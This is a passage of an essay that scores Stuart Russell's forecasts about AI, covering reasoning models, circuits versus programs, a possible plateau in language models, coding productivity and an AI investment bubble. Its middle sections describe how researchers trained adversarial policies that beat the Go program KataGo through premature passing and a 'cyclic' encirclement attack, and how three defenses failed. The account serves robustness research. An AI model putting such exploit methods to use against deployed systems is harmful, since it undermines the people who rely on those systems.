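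So Russell was wrong that machines would need to build their own library before they could plan usefully over a day, but he may well be right about robots and projects that last for months.

### Managing mental activity

AlphaGo considered an enormous number of positions for every move and handled each in the same way. Russell estimated that Lee Sedol took no more than a few thousand mental steps per move, but these steps were of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into smaller contests, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organize such varied thinking in a machine.

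He had worked on this problem since the 1980s. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), he and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with costs and benefits:

Value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action that looks best now − cost of the time it takes

The machine should do the most valuable computation available, and stop when no further computation is worth the time it takes. On Lex Fridman's podcast, Russell explained the idea with a choice between two moves in a game, where one is a certain draw and the other looks worse but has an uncertain value.

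For example, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the uncertain move has a 40 percent chance of winning and otherwise loses, that move is worth 0.4 on average. Without further thought, the machine should take the draw, worth 0.5. If thinking would reveal whether the uncertain move wins, the machine could play it when it does and take the draw otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Thinking about the uncertain move is therefore worth 0.2, minus the value of the time it takes, while thinking about the certain draw is worth nothing.

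Reasoning models learn to manage their thinking without doing this calculation. Training starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The training program rewards those that end in a correct answer and adjusts the network's connections to make similar reasoning more likely. Each extra word requires another pass through the network, so longer reasoning uses more computation, and later steps can build on what the model has already written.

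*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method in detail. As training went on, one of the company's models wrote longer answers and began to recheck its work, although nobody had shown it how. Its first-try accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

The result looks more like Lee Sedol's thinking than AlphaGo's. A reasoning model can set a subgoal, check a step, abandon an approach or try a small example first. But it doesn't explicitly estimate how useful its next thought will be. It relies on habits that were rewarded in training, which can fail on unfamiliar problems.

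People also still help decide how much a model thinks. Companies sell the same model at several effort settings, and more effort does not always help. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 points at "high" effort and 43 at the setting above it, though a one-point difference may be noise. A system that followed Russell and Wefald's rule would stop when further thought was no longer worthwhile, so customers would not need to choose a setting.

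### Were new ideas the bottleneck?

Russell's list depends on his broader claim that more engineers, more data and bigger computers would not produce general AI. He imagined a single team of the field's leading experts, with unlimited resources, combining their best existing ideas. Russell wrote that the resulting system would break in the real world and do "ridiculously stupid things". In February 2020 he told Woodson that he had "no doubt" current technology would not surpass human intelligence unless researchers solved the open problems. Two years later he still found it "overly optimistic" to rely on more data or computing power.

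Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's center, disagreed when the book came out. In his newsletter summary, he wrote that he could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell listed. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly betting on this.

Much of what happened next supports Shah. Models acquired language through scale, and with it a library of actions. Nobody had to build a separate component for inventing concepts or arranging actions into levels. Even reasoning models use a decades-old idea, reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. By the standard Russell used when he called Deep Blue a "demo", they would be demos too.

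The case for Russell is that training models to reason was itself one of the breakthroughs he predicted. It is an identifiable idea with a date, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's experiment also gives good reason to think that this training did something scaling alone had not. It more than quadrupled the network's accuracy without making the network larger or having it read a larger body of text. The training combined existing ideas, but that doesn't disqualify it, because Russell wrote that the most important advance on his list might come "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way".

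The second reading fits reasoning better and the first fits language better, so the broader claim is partly right. Russell was wrong to treat ideas and computation as alternatives. This kind of training can reward a correct attempt only if the model sometimes produces one, and on hard problems that takes a large model that has already learned a lot. The new idea therefore depended on scale, and it also made further scale more useful, because a reasoning model often finds a better answer when given more time. Russell's line about faster machines giving the wrong answer more quickly was fair in 2019, but it no longer describes the best systems.

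### Two side predictions

In 2018 Russell told Ford that an AGI able to read better than a kindergartner would soon surpass everything people have ever achieved, because it could read every book ever written.

He was right about knowledge. No person knows as much about as many subjects as a leading language model. Models were reading far above kindergarten level by 2023, but three years later the best agent still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Reading about a job did not teach models to do it reliably. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what any person has done, but that took years and a new kind of training.

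The prediction is best scored as partly right. Russell was arguably talking only about AGI, which doesn't exist yet, but his reason applies to any machine that reads. He also told Ford that superhuman tools for military and corporate strategy might arrive before machines could understand complex text, but machines that read such text came first.

The other prediction concerns probabilistic programming, in which a person writes a program describing what is known about some part of the world, including the uncertainties. A general-purpose algorithm then combines the program with data to infer what probably happened. Russell's group developed a language for this, and the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty uses the approach. The system's program describes how seismic waves travel through the earth and how noisy the detectors are, and the system infers which events were earthquakes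 and which might have been explosions.

Russell told Michael Wiederstein in a getAbstract interview dated 6 November 2019 that probabilistic programming was producing about 1,500 papers a year and "could be the next big wave, perhaps in combination with deep learning". GPT-3 appeared about seven months later, and the next big wave was language models. The word "could" makes his forecast a weak one, but it was wrong as a guess about what would come next. Probabilistic programming remains useful where experts understand a system well and data is scarce, but it did not become the basis of the most capable AI systems.

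## Was he right about the limits of deep learning?

Russell was right that a short program can do some things that a neural network of fixed size can't, and research he co-wrote exposed a surprising weakness in the best Go programs. But language models now run in loops, write out their steps and call other programs, so his argument applies to them much less than he suggests. In December 2025 he suggested that language models had reached a plateau, which proved wrong within a year.

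### Circuits and programs

Russell's hopes for probabilistic programming fit his broader complaint that since 2012 researchers have trained almost nothing but circuits, by which he means fixed networks of connected elements. He made the complaint on the AI Futures podcast in February 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the episode. He considers programs, which are sets of instructions that can loop and call themselves, "massively more expressive and capable than circuits".

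The board game Go gives a good example. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. As Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, explain, a player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which Go players call its liberties. A short program can find a group and its liberties:

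1. Put one stone of the group on a list.
2. Take a stone off the list, mark it as counted and look at the points next to it. Record the empty ones, and add any new stones of the same color to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

The same three steps work for a group of 3 stones or 300, because the loop simply runs for longer.

A neural network does the same amount of computation however large a group of stones is, because the board passes through a fixed number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of work. In a convolutional network, the usual type for Go, a layer typically combines information from each point and its immediate neighbors. After ten layers, information about a stone has moved at most ten points. On a large enough board, no part of that network could receive information from both ends of a chain more than twenty points across.

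Real Go boards are not that large, though, and a better-designed circuit needs few layers. If one stage has worked out which stones connect within some distance, the next stage can join those links and double the distance. Nine doublings cover 2^9 = 512 steps, which is more than the 361 points on the board. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this for transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). They showed that the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

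A fixed circuit could in principle recognize every group in ordinary Go. Russell's argument is more convincing as a claim about learning. A loop repeats one step, so a system that has learned the step can recognize a group of any shape. A circuit may have to learn many shapes and sizes separately, and can fail on those that were rare in training.

### When a model writes out its steps

The main reply to Russell is that a language model runs its network again for every word it writes, so the network is the body of a loop and the text serves as its memory. A reasoning model could find a Go group by writing down each stone as it counted.

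In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how intermediate steps expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no intermediate steps can't handle inputs of every length on some simple step-by-step problems, such as deciding whether a chain of links connects two points. A few intermediate steps barely help. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient.

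These theorems show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them. A model can also lose track of which step it is on in a long calculation. It would be simpler for the model to write the three-step program above and have a computer run it.

Russell could point out that the model succeeds by using a program, which does show that programs are valuable. But he was arguing that the field is stuck in a "fundamentally impoverished" paradigm, and developers have added loops and programs without giving up trained networks. His objection now applies only to training, because a model still learns by adjusting the connections of a circuit.

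### The attack on KataGo

The best evidence for Russell's view comes from KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

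In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to make one particular opponent blunder, against KataGo. Their program played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's connection strengths.

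The attacker's first strategy got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but it relied on a computer Go scoring rule that gave the attacker credit for stones human players would treat as dead. The team therefore stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found the "cyclic" attack.

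In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses the whole ring.

The patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the attacker when it played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 percent. The original version lost more than 97 percent of its games at superhuman settings and 72 percent with 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the attacker loses to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go.

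The attack also works on other programs, but much less reliably if the attacker has trained only against KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. People can adapt the attack better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without direct help from a computer. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero and thought an intermediate player could use the method, according to Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023). In the news report quoted in Daily Kos' *A man beat a machine at Go*, Pelrine said a human would find the encirclement "quite easy to spot".

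Russell told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Marcus quotes the remark approvingly in *David beats Go-liath*. Russell was right, because KataGo had superhuman results against people but lacked a piece of understanding that beginners pick up quickly. He also thought this failure revealed a fundamental flaw in deep learning itself, which is harder to establish.

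### Three defenses that failed

A single weakness would matter less if a little extra training could remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Russell did not co-write this paper, but several of his earlier co-authors did.

KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defense. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from positions that showed the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after the researchers trained that attacker further, it won 92 percent of games with only a slight change of strategy. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, that won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. The developer added examples of the new attacks in February 2024, but another cyclic attack still won 56 percent of games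 against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

For the second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 90 percent of games against it, and 42 percent when the defender used 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which took less than 5 percent as much computing power to train as the defender, won 81 percent at 512 visits.

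The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The researchers trained one to professional level, but it also lost to cyclic attacks.

More search and more defensive training help, but neither has produced a program that reliably withstands a new attacker. In December 2025, Shih and colleagues still listed KataGo's exploitability among the known flaws of programs trained this way.

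### Do circuits explain the failure?

Russell's circuit argument suggests that KataGo learned what most groups look like without learning what a group is. The experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. KataGo's network has forty blocks of layers, enough for information to cross the board several times, so lack of depth is probably not the whole problem.

The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the cause. It doesn't test Russell's explanation, because a transformer choosing a Go move is also a circuit of fixed depth. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter an attack on a large ring, because neither side discovers the tactic.

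The nine rounds of training give Russell some support. The defender saw many rings under attack and still lost to new variations that look barely different to a human player. This looks more like learning a collection of cases than learning a rule. However, each attacker in those rounds was a retrained version of the one before, so the defender may not have practiced against very varied attacks.

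A better test would give a Go network a built-in loop and train it by self-play. If it also lost to the cyclic attack, self-play would be the more likely cause. If it learned to count groups of every size, Russell's explanation would look much stronger.

KataGo also shows why a loop is not enough by itself. Its search is a program that, at 10 million visits, runs the network an enormous number of times per move. But if the network misjudges rings in every position, the search mostly repeats the same mistake. Repetition helps only when the repeated step performs the missing computation, as in the program for finding a group.

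This limits how far the Go results apply to LLMs. Language models learn from text by millions of people, so they are not trained mainly against copies of themselves, and they can write a correct group-finding program on request. But a system can be excellent on average and still fail badly when someone searches for its weak points, and Tseng and colleagues note that language models and image classifiers have this problem too. That is a good reason not to trust an AI system with something important just because its test scores are high, but it doesn't show that language models will stop improving.

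### Have language models reached a plateau?

In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), Russell was skeptical that chatbots would lead to AGI. "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," he said, because developers had used up all the high-quality text. The table shows how well this and his other recent claims about deep learning have held up.

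| Date | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2023 | People were "far too hasty" to call machines superhuman | Right |
| Feb. 2023 | The Go result exposes a fundamental flaw in deep learning | Partly right: the weakness is real, but its cause is unsettled |
| Dec. 2025 | LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau" | Wrong |
| Dec. 2025 and Feb. 2026 | Evidence of coding gains is "pretty mixed", and the gains might be illusory | Partly right |
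| Feb. 2026 | Scaling reasoning models will not be enough for AGI | Too early to say |
| Feb. 2026 | AI may need billions of examples where a person needs four or five | Partly right |
| Feb. 2026 | AI investment is a bubble, which will burst without major breakthroughs | Too early to say, leaning right |

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful check on the plateau claim because it doesn't depend much on stored knowledge. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), when people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain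 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

Developers may have trained on similar games once the test was public, which could explain some of that rise. But results on the Remote Labor Index and in mathematics also rose steeply over the same period, and it is hard to believe that progress has plateaued in all three. Many experts changed their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how doubts in 2025 that AGI would arrive soon gave way in early 2026 to predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion.

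Russell hedged with "may", and his concern about the supply of text was reasonable. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the latest AI100 study also finds scaling running into limits. But Russell was wrong to expect progress to slow when the text ran out, because reasoning models also learn from problems with checkable answers, which developers can keep making.

By February he was making a separate claim about that newer method. The podcast host said that people had first expected larger language models to be sufficient for AGI and had then moved on to scaling reasoning models. Russell answered both ideas with "No, that's not correct." AGI hasn't arrived, so nothing has refuted him, but reasoning models have improved so much since February that his claim now looks less likely to hold.

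Russell compared the industry to someone who sees a steam generator the size of a living room and keeps enlarging it until it can power a city. The history of steam power supports scaling more than he implied. Many of the largest power stations still run on steam, although engineers had to replace the piston engine with the turbine to reach that size. AI could likewise advance through a few important redesigns and a great deal of scaling.

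### Billions of examples

Russell said that current systems might need four or five billion examples to learn what a person can learn from four or five. The gap is large for initial training. A child hears an estimated 100 million words or fewer by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition on training models with less text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a hundred thousand times as much language.

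Once trained, however, a model can now pick up many new rules from a handful of examples, as a person does. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same foundation, the model sees a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another and must produce the next result. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent.

Russell's figure is therefore fair for building a model but not for using one. Comparing training data is also somewhat unfair to the machine, because a person starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. The Go results still support him in one respect, since KataGo trained on large numbers of cyclic positions and didn't learn a shape that amateurs master easily.

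### Coding gains and the bubble

Russell told Whitworth that the evidence for AI's usefulness was "pretty mixed, even for routine software production". On the podcast he went a little further and said that independent studies suggested the gains "might be illusory", because programmers lose time checking the code and fixing its errors.

The best-known study supporting his view is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, which is good evidence against relying on programmers' own impressions.

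*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), published later in the same month as the podcast, describes METR's attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first study now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both results were uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

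So "pretty mixed" was a fair description in December 2025. Russell's stronger claim was already becoming dated when he made it, and models have improved a great deal since. But faster programming does not automatically make a company more profitable. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo saw "zero financial payoff" from AI for American companies outside the technology sector.

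Russell's bubble forecast depends on that payoff. He put investment at around $3 trillion from 2026 to 2028 and argued that current technology couldn't earn enough to justify it. He told Whitworth that the Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in today's money, so $3 trillion is about 115 times as much. He put the chance of the bubble bursting at 75 percent, which matches the 25 percent chance of breakthroughs coming first that he later described to Bomke.

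In November 2026, the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). The European Central Bank found that most of the large American cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in and increasingly borrowing to cover the difference. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since October.

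A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, caused part of the fall, and rising interest rates probably contributed. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, so demand for its chips had not collapsed. *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026) firmly answers no. The fall makes Russell's forecast more plausible, but a real burst would probably also involve large cuts in spending on data centers.

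Even then, Russell could be right about the bubble and wrong about the technology. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000 because they had paid too much too early, and the internet kept growing. Croucher makes a similar distinction when he interprets November's losses as a reaction to how companies pay for AI. A crash would support Russell's reasoning as well as his forecast only if it came because the models had stopped getting better, and in November they were still improving quickly.
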